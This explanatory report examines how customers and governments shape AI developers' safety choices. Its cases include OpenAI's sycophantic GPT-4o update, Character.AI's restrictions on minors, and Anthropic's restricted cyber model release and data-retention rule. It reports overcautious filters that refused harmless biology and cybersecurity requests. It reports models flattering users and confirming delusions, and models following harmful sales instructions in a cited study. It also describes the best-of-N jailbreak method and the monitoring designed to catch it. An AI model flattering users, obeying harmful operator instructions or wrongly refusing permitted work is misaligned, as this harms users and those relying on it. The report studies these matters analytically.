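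Anthropic later found ways to sell the model's results without giving customers direct access to the model. From August, business customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest repairs, but could not give it their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer, because a malicious user gets only a repair or a security alert and cannot steer the model towards an attack.

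Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for direct access under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malicious software and confirming flaws. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
- **Red Team Access** lets organisations carry out authorised attacks to test security. They must provide evidence of their expertise, and up to 75 people in each may use it.
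- **Specialized Access** covers tests on systems such as power grids and aircraft software. Anthropic reviews every application together with the American government, and the limit is 25 people.

OpenAI at first gave more people access to its cyber tools. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified users fewer refusals, and in April it added tiers, the highest of which unlocked a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's much shorter list of users. In OpenAI's own example, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 refuses to write an attack on a known software flaw, while the version for trusted users writes a working demonstration.

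The two companies' approaches soon became more alike. Leicht notes in *Cut Off* that OpenAI also limited the release of its next specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, under a programme called Daybreak. In June, at the administration's request, OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.6, a general model, only to partners that the American government had approved. OpenAI now considers each applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion may favour large software companies, because their repairs protect more people.

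### What restricted release does to governance

The Mythos restriction gave partners useful time to find flaws. By early June, they had found more than 10,000 serious ones by Anthropic's count, and the company expected many others to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. But finding flaws had become easier than fixing them. Anthropic described checking, reporting and patching as the bottleneck, so some of the benefit depended on overworked software maintainers.

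Restricted release also lets a developer test a model in real work, but trusted partners mostly show how well it does permitted tasks and reveal less about how criminals would get around its safeguards. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had government bodies and private testers spend thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards.

Even so, the timing of that launch looks odd. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough to offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, but Fable 5 was on sale within ten days. Anthropic probably settled for crude safeguards. It had said that the difficulty was making them both strong and precise, and Fable 5's were strong enough to annoy many users. These safeguards sent questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8, so Anthropic could sell the new model to most customers while restricting its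 most dangerous skills. Commercial pressure may have hurried this compromise, but it was reasonable.

Holding Mythos back may have cost Anthropic less than it appears. Leicht notes that the company was so short of computing capacity that it was seeking deals to use less busy data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI. It might have struggled to serve an expensive model to everyone in April even if the model had been harmless.

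A restricted list also gives the customers on it an advantage to protect. Elisity, a security company, advertises itself as the first in its line of business to announce that it had joined Anthropic's programme. Escape, another security company, announced that it had joined both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes within days. Companies that advertise their access have little reason to want the list opened to competitors. Leicht expects access to go increasingly to large American firms and to the few start-ups that can afford lawyers and lobbyists.

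The October rules partly contradict that forecast, since independent researchers can apply and small testing firms have their own route to approval. They also replaced a hand-picked list with published requirements, so rejected applicants have something specific to dispute. But joining early brought a lasting advantage, because Anthropic is moving existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access, the most powerful tier, while telling newcomers that running critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify them for it. Those members include Amazon and Google, which also own shares in Anthropic and resell its models. They may well deserve their places, given how much of the world's software they maintain, but no independent body decides whether they do.

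Privileged customers can also influence safeguards. Anthropic keeps data from Fable and Mythos users for 30 days so it can investigate misuse, and in June it admitted that this rule had "real costs for us with customers". By November it was developing a system to monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until the system is ready, eligible members of the verification programme that were already exempt from data storage may remain exempt for Mythos 5.2.

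## How do users' habits and attachments affect decisions about safety?

Business customers tell an AI company what they want in meetings and contract negotiations. Most people who use ChatGPT never contact its maker, OpenAI, so the company has to infer what they want from their behavior, such as whether they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer and whether they come back the next day. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, partly because these signals were favorable, although some of its own testers had doubts.

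### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI updated it every few months. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose the April 2025 update from the many candidate versions its engineers had made. The company kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety, then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

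OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, tried a new version called HH by hand. They thought it felt wrong because it was too eager to keep a conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users began complaining at once. When one user mockingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

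Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but not how many had used HH, the version being replaced.

OpenAI's longer post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that the company trusted good test results over the subjective doubts of a few expert testers, a decision it now calls "the wrong call". None of its launch checks measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

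The two accounts differ on what OpenAI knew. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that the testers worried mostly about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if that discussion never reached the formal review. The testers could advise against a launch but could not stop one. OpenAI has since promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

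The rollback also removed less of the sycophancy than it seemed to. The restored version, called GG, dated from late March, and Altman said publicly that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. Users had noticed the more extreme sycophancy within two days, but a milder form stayed in the default model until August.

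The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some crises would have happened anyway among hundreds of millions of users, so the count cannot show how many the chatbot caused. HH cannot explain all of them either, because Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT and whose parents later sued OpenAI, died two weeks before HH came out.

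### How approval becomes a training signal

After pretraining, OpenAI trains a model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rates the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

Because users aren't available to rate the millions of practice answers a model produces in training, developers usually train a second model on past ratings to predict how a user would rate each new answer. OpenAI has not explained precisely how it did this for HH. It has said that the update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

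A small change in weighting can be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than an honest one. Suppose a model can give an honest or a flattering answer to someone with a poor business plan, and each answer's total score is a weighted average of a main score and a predicted user rating. The numbers are invented.

| | Main score | Predicted user rating | Total, 20% weight on ratings | Total, 30% weight on ratings |
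|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Flattering answer | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once ratings carry more than 25% of the weight. Training then makes flattery more likely in similar conversations, so a small difference in score can produce a large change in behaviour.

The main problem with users' ratings is their timing. People rate an answer within seconds of reading it, when they know how it made them feel but not whether, for example, a business it encouraged will fail. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting the quirks of the people who evaluate them without giving better answers. OpenAI could not simply discard the ratings, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Experts cited by Fortune (2025) saw no easy fix and thought a full one would require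 substantial changes to how companies train models.

Return rates have a different weakness. They can favor a flattering version of a model even when the flattery drives some users away. Suppose a company gives an honest version of its model to 10,000 people and a flattering version to another 10,000. Of the first group, 5,000 return the next day. In the second group, the praise annoys 200 people who would otherwise have returned but brings back 400 who would not have, so 5,200 return and the flattering version wins. Return rates also count against the honest version anyone who got a good answer from it and had no reason to come back.

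The test would also miss rare harm. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is seven people in a group of 10,000. If the flattering version raised that number to ten, nobody could tell the increase from chance. The company would also count those ten people as satisfied users if they talked to the chatbot every night.

OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use was a poor measure of benefit. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, so the finding doesn't prove that heavy use made anyone unwell. But a company trying to increase frequent use would, by its own measure, succeed most with the people who were doing worst.

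In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it cared less about how long people spent in the product than about whether they had done what they came to do, and that less time was often a good sign. It also said that it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful. Return visits are a reasonable measure of usefulness for most users, but not for someone who returns every day to have a delusion confirmed.

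### Removing GPT-4o, twice

In the same August post, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. That month it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, compared the two models in October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

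Many users hated the change from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Some called GPT-5 cold and felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026), in the same month that it acknowledged the model's failings with vulnerable people. The retreat was partial, because GPT-5 remained the default and most people use the free version of ChatGPT.

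OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed time to move creative work to another model, and that others preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It said their feedback had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

If OpenAI calculated the 0.1% from the 800 million weekly users it had in October 2025, it represented about 800,000 people. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so its share among those who could must have been higher. The figure is good evidence that OpenAI could now retire the model without much harm to its business, but only weak evidence that few people would mind. The announcement gave low use and better replacements as the reasons, and did not mention safety.

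Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were making their own replacements. These would presumably lack any protections OpenAI had built into ChatGPT itself.

### The push for daily users

By October 2025 OpenAI was worried that it was losing users because of its safer model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He wrote that the new version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

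That month Altman also announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could therefore relax some restrictions. Users could choose a friendlier personality, and adults would later be able to have erotic conversations. The improvement in GPT-5 was real, so OpenAI was not simply retreating under pressure. But the company was judging both the danger to users and its own business needs, and it announced that the danger had passed in the same month that it urgently wanted more people to come back each day.

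On 1 December, two weeks after Google released a better model, Altman declared a "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes a memo in which he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, which would take priority over advertising and autonomous agents. He wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable, more personalised and able to handle a wider range of questions, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

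The term "code red" may make the situation sound more desperate than it was. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, says in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company repeatedly uses such declarations to focus staff on one goal. None of the goals reported from the memo involved weakening a safeguard. Making a chatbot faster and more reliable doesn't threaten anyone's mental health, but personalisation is riskier, because OpenAI's post-mortem had found that a chatbot's memory of a user could sometimes make sycophancy worse.

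### Advertising

OpenAI delayed advertising only briefly. It introduced ads for Americans on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go, a few days before it retired GPT-4o, as ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) notes. In January, it had published limits on the ads. They would be labelled and kept separate from answers, and would not influence those answers. Advertisers would not see conversations, and OpenAI would not sell them users' data. It would not show ads to users it believed to be under 18, or beside sensitive subjects such as health and politics. It also promised not to optimise ChatGPT for the time users spend on it.

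Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the decision, wrote in the New York Times that the first ads would probably respect these limits. She feared later ones would not, because advertising income would give the company strong reasons to override its own rules. Anthropic mocked the plan in Super Bowl commercials in which a chatbot slips sales pitches into personal advice. Altman called the commercials dishonest and said OpenAI would never insert ads that way, partly because users would reject them. He also argued that advertising lets people who cannot afford a subscription use AI. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, so it gives up much less by refusing ads than OpenAI would.

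Altman is probably right about crude ads, which users would see and complain about. Hitzig is worried about something harder to see, the incentive to keep users talking. A subscriber's extra conversations only add to the company's costs, but with advertising each one is another chance to show an ad. Advertising therefore makes the promise not to optimise for time spent the hardest one to keep, and outsiders have almost no way to check whether the company is keeping it.

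### Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and many of its users have been teenagers. It first trained its own models but later saved money by adapting models that other developers had published, so by 2026 it was no longer close to the frontier. Its case is still relevant because it depended on users' attachment even more than OpenAI did, and it eventually took its main product away from some of those users.

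In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Garcia (2025) alleged in Senate testimony in September 2025 that companies had deliberately made chatbots flattering and humanlike to hook children, because a child's emotional dependence was worth money to them. Other families also sued. Law360 reported that Character.AI and Google, which had paid $2.7 billion in a 2024 deal with the company, agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the cases, including ones over the suicides of two teenagers. The settlements left the allegations about the product's design untested at trial.

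By then the company had restricted its younger users. On 29 October 2025 it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chats by 25 November, according to Fortune (2025). Until then they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit that would gradually fall. The company attributed the decision partly to questions from regulators. Minors could still use other features, including one for making interactive stories, as the Kentucky Attorney General pointed out in a complaint against the company. Jones reported in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that teenagers were still upset.

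Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year later. It would be easy to conclude that protecting children had ruined it, but the figures mostly point elsewhere. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays several from a court declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams:

| | Average or peak per month |
|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2024 | $13.8 million |
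| Computing costs, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing costs, January to August 2026 | About $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | About $2.5 million |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | $5.3 million |

In 2025, when the restrictions applied only for the last few weeks, computing alone cost Character.ai nearly twice what it earned in its best month. Even if it had matched that best month throughout 2026, it would still have lost about $4.2 million a month before paying its lawyers. The company admitted that its business was unsustainable even without its legal problems (Koebler, 2026, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*).

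The restrictions could still have hastened the company's end. Minors made up at least 2.1 million of the roughly 21 million users whose data the company later put up for sale, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off*. Fewer conversations meant fewer ads and perhaps fewer subscriptions. But computing costs also rise with every conversation, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). The average user cost more to serve than they brought in, so having fewer chats with teenagers may have reduced the company's losses.

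Settling this would take monthly revenue and costs from before and after November 2025, separated by users' age, which do not seem to be public. The company's statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and does not mention the limits on minors, though "regulatory" might include them. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that state attorneys general cited more than 20 million monthly users in a notice filed with the bankruptcy court. If that figure is recent, the platform still had many users after the restrictions.

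So the restrictions were probably not the main cause, and nobody outside the company can say whether they hastened or delayed the bankruptcy. The lawsuits arose from harm that the restrictions came too late to prevent. Their role is clearer, since the company says that legal costs contributed.

### When users are right to complain

Users also catch faults that a company has missed. Within two days, the people who made fun of HH identified a problem that OpenAI's automated tests and A/B test had both failed to detect. A month earlier, Altman had received some of the first signs of trouble in strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Some complaints about GPT-5 had nothing to do with dependence. A novelist who finds that a new model writes worse dialogue has found a real defect, and OpenAI has admitted that its models sometimes refuse harmless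 requests or preach.

A company that ignored complaints whenever it had made a model safer would miss such defects. But a thumbs-down from the novelist looks the same as one from someone whose delusion the new model did not support, and daily return rates don't distinguish the two either. To tell them apart, OpenAI would have to read conversations or interview people. Both are slower, and reading conversations intrudes on users' privacy.

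Taking a model away can itself do harm. OpenAI encountered this problem years before ChatGPT, when its technology powered Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends. After Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Such people are at risk if the chatbot handles a crisis badly, and perhaps also if it disappears suddenly. No published study seems to compare the two risks for GPT-4o.

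Warning people and reducing access gradually should lower the second risk. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before the final retirement of GPT-4o, and Character.AI reduced teenagers' chat time over about four weeks. Neither period is long for someone who has talked to the same chatbot every day for a year. A longer transition would be kinder to those users, but it would also keep the model available to the people it was harming, and the company would keep collecting their subscription fees.

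## Do business customers reward safety or resist it?

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, argued at a Wired event in December 2025 that the market will reward safe AI because no customer asks for a less safe product. She compared Anthropic's openness about its models' flaws to a carmaker publishing crash tests. Crash tests do help sell cars, but they mostly measure how well a car protects its occupants, and few buyers ask what it would do to a pedestrian. Businesses that buy AI also seem to ask mostly about risks to themselves and seldom about risks to others.

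InterCapital, an investment firm, makes a stronger version of the claim. It says Anthropic's legal structure and safety research have made the company the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare, where buyers check a supplier's governance before they sign. But InterCapital is describing a company about to sell shares, and Anthropic's dealings with those industries in 2026 were more difficult than this account suggests.

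### What buyers choose

In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time, according to data from the corporate-card company Ramp cited by Axios. Payments are better evidence than opinions, but they don't show which buyers valued Anthropic's caution and which wanted the best coding model.

Surveys may also come from firms with a financial interest in the results. InterCapital cites "independent" survey data in which Claude has between 42% and 54% of businesses' coding work, against about 21% for OpenAI. Those figures match ones that Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm and major investor in Anthropic, published in July and December 2025.

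The speed at which businesses adopt new models also suggests that they do little checking first. According to Menlo's July report, 45% of Anthropic's users had switched to Claude Sonnet 4 within a month of its release. That leaves little time for companies to run their own safety tests, so most of those customers probably relied on Anthropic's. There seems to be no public survey of how much performance buyers would give up for a more careful developer.

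Purchasing advice gives a better idea of what buyers mean by safety. In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the analyst firm Forrester told clients to make suppliers disclose which models they use, where data goes and what guardrails apply, and to tighten contract terms on logging and retention. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, suggests asking who can see the data, who holds the encryption keys and which countries' authorities could access the servers. These are sensible questions, but a developer could have good answers to them all even if its model weights were poorly protected.

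### Anthropic's data retention rule

Many businesses have negotiated zero data retention, under which the developer deletes their prompts and the model's answers after processing them. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule with Claude Fable 5. The rule covered all traffic on that model and others as capable, including traffic through cloud providers. Forrester pointed out that it overrode existing agreements and that customers could not opt out. Customers could still use older Claude models on the old terms.

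The reason was that a filter checking one request at a time can't detect some attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A system that records attempts and cuts the attacker off after ten reduces that chance to about 10%.

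By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded the access. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data. It would delete nearly all the data after 30 days but could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

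Microsoft limited its employees' use of Fable 5 within a day while its lawyers studied the rule, according to a Verge report relayed by Reuters. Microsoft was selling the model to its own cloud customers at the time. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. DeepLearning.AI reports that many businesses also declined to use the model.

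Their caution was reasonable. In 2025, a court hearing the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that customers with zero retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data.

Some customers supported the rule. *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* reproduces endorsements from the security chiefs of Databricks and Stripe. Anthropic chose them for its own help page, so they are weak evidence of how common the view was. By September, Stripe was praising a new arrangement that would keep the logs in Stripe's own Amazon account.

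In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that its data-logging rule would be unpopular and would endanger its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) to keep offering zero data retention. It noted that some recent models had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for detecting suspicious patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them.

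News of Anthropic's retreat came the next day. Reuters cited a source who said Anthropic had been working on the change with more than 100 customers for months. If so, OpenAI's announcement did not prompt the new design, though it may have made Anthropic hurry.

Anthropic called the design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer keeps the data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data for signs of serious misuse and sends any warning to the customer's security staff, so no Anthropic employee needs to read anything. Anthropic consulted a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A public beta opened in late November, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI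 activity without retaining your data*.

Anthropic's list of terms, *Covered Models*, still gave 30 days as the default retention period in November, so Willing's headline that Anthropic dropped the retention requirement goes too far. Customers had changed who holds the data and who reads it, but most of the monitoring across requests remained.

The interim terms were a bigger concession. From 1 September, eligible customers could use Fable 5 with no data retention until the new system was ready. Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that it was "not sufficient" to check each interaction separately and then discard the data. For nearly three months before the beta opened, it therefore accepted a level of monitoring for some customers that it had just called inadequate. It limited the offer to internal business uses, kept its real-time filters on and reserved the right to withdraw it. A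 large bank is also unlikely to use the model for hacking, but criminals had already stolen some business customers' login details, and Anthropic had given those thefts as a reason for keeping data.

The permanent design also has a weakness. Sending warnings to the customer works well when an outsider has stolen the customer's password, but badly when the customer is the culprit. OpenAI's system sends OpenAI the category and severity of each alert, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act. Anthropic's announcement doesn't describe Anthropic receiving equivalent information.

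### Did the rule cost Anthropic sales?

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026, to 45% over three months according to an early figure in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention among the likely reasons and notes that the prospectus discusses the problem. He also lists customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models, a strong new model from OpenAI and a possible seasonal dip.

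The timing is consistent with the rule having reduced revenue. The American government had kept Fable 5 off the market for most of June, so almost all of the rule's cost would have fallen in July and August. But Anthropic's price cuts reduced revenue in the same quarter, and a customer that refused Fable could keep paying for an older Claude model. Isolating the rule's effect would require comparing spending by customers that had zero retention with spending by similar customers that did not. Anthropic has not published those figures.

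Anthropic imposed a safeguard even though it expected to lose business as a result, and it resisted customers' objections for 12 weeks before offering an exemption. The customers that persuaded it were large, regulated and organised, and a small company with the same objection would have had to wait for them. One group that helped design the replacement brings together the security chiefs of the largest American banks.

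### Wrongly refused requests

Anthropic admitted at the launch of Fable 5 that the filters that passed some requests to an older model also caught harmless ones. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, so a business running 1,000 sessions a day could have up to 50 interrupted. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever a request went to the older model, but Fortune (2026) reports that its initial decision to obscure when safeguards were active upset AI researchers.

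Biology was the worst affected subject, because Anthropic had deliberately blocked nearly all of it. This mainly inconvenienced biologists and doctors. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months.

Anthropic then narrowed the filters. In August it cut biology-related interruptions by about 85%, mainly by letting through everyday health questions, study help and clinical tasks. Fable 5.1, released in early September, cut false alarms about cybersecurity by 60%, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'*.

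A developer can reduce false alarms without reducing safety by making a filter better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones. Simply raising the threshold for blocking also reduces false alarms, but it lets more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says it took the first approach for biology. It rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts, retrained it, and checked that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests. Outsiders can't confirm this because the announcement doesn't include how many dangerous requests the old and new filters missed.

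Anthropic has kept its restrictions on the most hazardous work. In August, Fable 5 still did not answer requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which made it useless for professional drug development. Drug companies have large budgets for AI, so this restriction probably lost Anthropic some revenue. Anthropic has since set up a verification programme that gives life scientists looser safeguards.

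### When the customer's instructions cause the harm

A business that offers a model to the public writes standing instructions for it, called a system prompt. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested what happens when those instructions put sales ahead of the user's safety. Both work for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research.

The study used 32 scenarios about healthcare, finance, law, travel and shopping. In each, the model had a list of products to sell, and the products with the highest profit margins were also the most likely to harm the user. Each scenario was run at five levels of pressure. At the lowest level, the model had no commercial goal. At the next three, it was told in turn to help customers find suitable products, to meet sales targets and to maximise revenue. At the highest level, only revenue counted, and the model had to leave out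 any caveat that might put a buyer off.

One AI model played the user, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the conversation from 1, meaning the tested model protected the user, to 10, meaning it complied fully with harmful instructions. Petrova and Burden called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure. Grok 4.1, for example, told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions and discouraged them from asking a doctor.

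| Model and developer | Catastrophic failures | In healthcare | Correlation between severity of harm and compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | 0% | None |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 2% | 0% | None |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 17% | 31% | 0.19 |
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 26% | 40% | 0.48 |
| Qwen 3 235B (Alibaba) | 27% | 39% | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 29% | 37% | 0.17 |
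| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 32% | 24% | None |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | 41% | 54% | 0.29 |

The title refers to the last column. No model showed a statistically significant drop in obedience as the possible harm grew, and five became more obedient. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the severe scenarios also differed from the mild ones in other ways. Many of the severe scenarios may have been medical, and most of the models did worst in healthcare.

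The size of the effect is also uncertain. Petrova and Burden report that extreme pressure raised harmful compliance by 504% from an average score of 1.08, which would put the new average near 6.5. That is hard to reconcile with failure rates that average 22% across the eight models at what their table describes as the extreme level. Some failures had nothing to do with commerce. Mistral Large, under instructions to put safety first, helped a 19-year-old plan a trip to Syria and deceive their parents about it.

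Claude's scores as the judge correlated strongly with human raters' scores (0.84), and a check for whether it favoured Claude models found almost no bias. The conversations were simulated and in English, and all eight models are now old.

The experiment measured how models behave, not what their developers decided or how often real businesses write such instructions. Anthropic's model did best, even though businesses supply about 85% of the company's revenue. Eight models are too few to support a general rule, but the result counts against the simplest version of the worry, which is that dependence on business customers leads developers to train models that obey those customers unconditionally.

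### Can corporate customers raise a supplier's standards?

In other industries, business customers sometimes reward safety. *Socially responsible corporate customers*, by Rui Dai, Hao Liang and Lilian Ng (2021), examined social responsibility ratings for companies and their suppliers in many countries. Improvements in these ratings spread from customers to suppliers, but not from suppliers to customers. The study found some evidence that responsible companies choose responsible suppliers. To test whether customers also change how their suppliers behave, it compared companies where shareholder proposals on social issues had narrowly passed with companies where they had narrowly failed. The two groups should be much alike, so later differences between their suppliers probably stem from the vote. Evidence from scandals over the customers' own products also suggested that customers influence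 their suppliers.

Customer pressure on a supplier works best when the customer can see the harm, risks its own reputation and can buy elsewhere. A clothing brand whose supplier runs a dangerous factory may meet all three conditions, since inspectors can visit the factory, newspapers will name the brand and other factories can make its clothes.

A shop that uses an AI chatbot can see when it gives a shopper bad advice, and the shopper will blame the shop. But the shop can't see whether the developer has properly tested the model for its ability to help make weapons, and nobody will blame the shop if a stranger uses the same model to attack a hospital. Only a few developers make frontier models, and a customer who leaves one over its safety record may find the others no better.

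Even customers who would benefit from a safeguard have reason to refuse it. Suppose letting the developer keep data costs each of 1,000 businesses $1, and each business that agrees prevents attacks that would have cost the whole group $3, or $0.003 per business. If all agree, each comes out ahead by $2. But any one business saves $1 by refusing and loses only $0.003 from the attacks it would have prevented. Anthropic's worry about competitors that did not follow reflects the same problem among developers.

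Pogorelec describes an operation that Anthropic documented in September. It targeted about 50 organisations and used an AI agent that handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. Any of Anthropic's customers could be targeted in a similar operation, but a customer that accepts more monitoring mostly protects other companies.

When a customer is legally responsible for harm to others, that harm can hurt the customer too. A bank may not pay much to stop Claude from helping a stranger hack, but it will pay to stop its own AI agent from breaking into another company's computers, because the bank would be legally responsible. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards looks for agents that do this, and the banks helped design it.

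## What happens when a government customer and the public want different things?

In the 1970s, American law required companies with federal contracts to make an effort to employ women. Gerald Salancik used this rule to test whether a powerful customer can change a company's conduct. In *Interorganizational Dependence and Responsiveness to Affirmative Action* (1979), he compared how much defence contractors depended on the government with how favourably they replied to women who asked about jobs. The more dependent companies replied more favourably, and the correlation was strong. Similarly, in the Israeli case study in Pfeffer and Salancik's book, managers whose firms sold more to the government would give up more profit to invest in an area the government wanted to develop.

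Writing a friendly letter takes little effort, so Salancik's study is better evidence of what companies tell outsiders than of whom they hire. But hiring moved in the same direction between 1974 and 1980, when women's and minorities' share of jobs rose more at workplaces with federal contracts than at others.

By Salancik's measure, Anthropic should have found the Pentagon easy to refuse. Its main agreement with the military was worth at most $200 million over two years, less than 1% of its revenue at the February 2026 rate, though it also sold to the military through defence contractors. Anthropic did refuse, and the government then threatened much of the rest of its revenue.

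### The contract and the two restrictions

The fullest public account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and won the $200 million agreement in July 2025.

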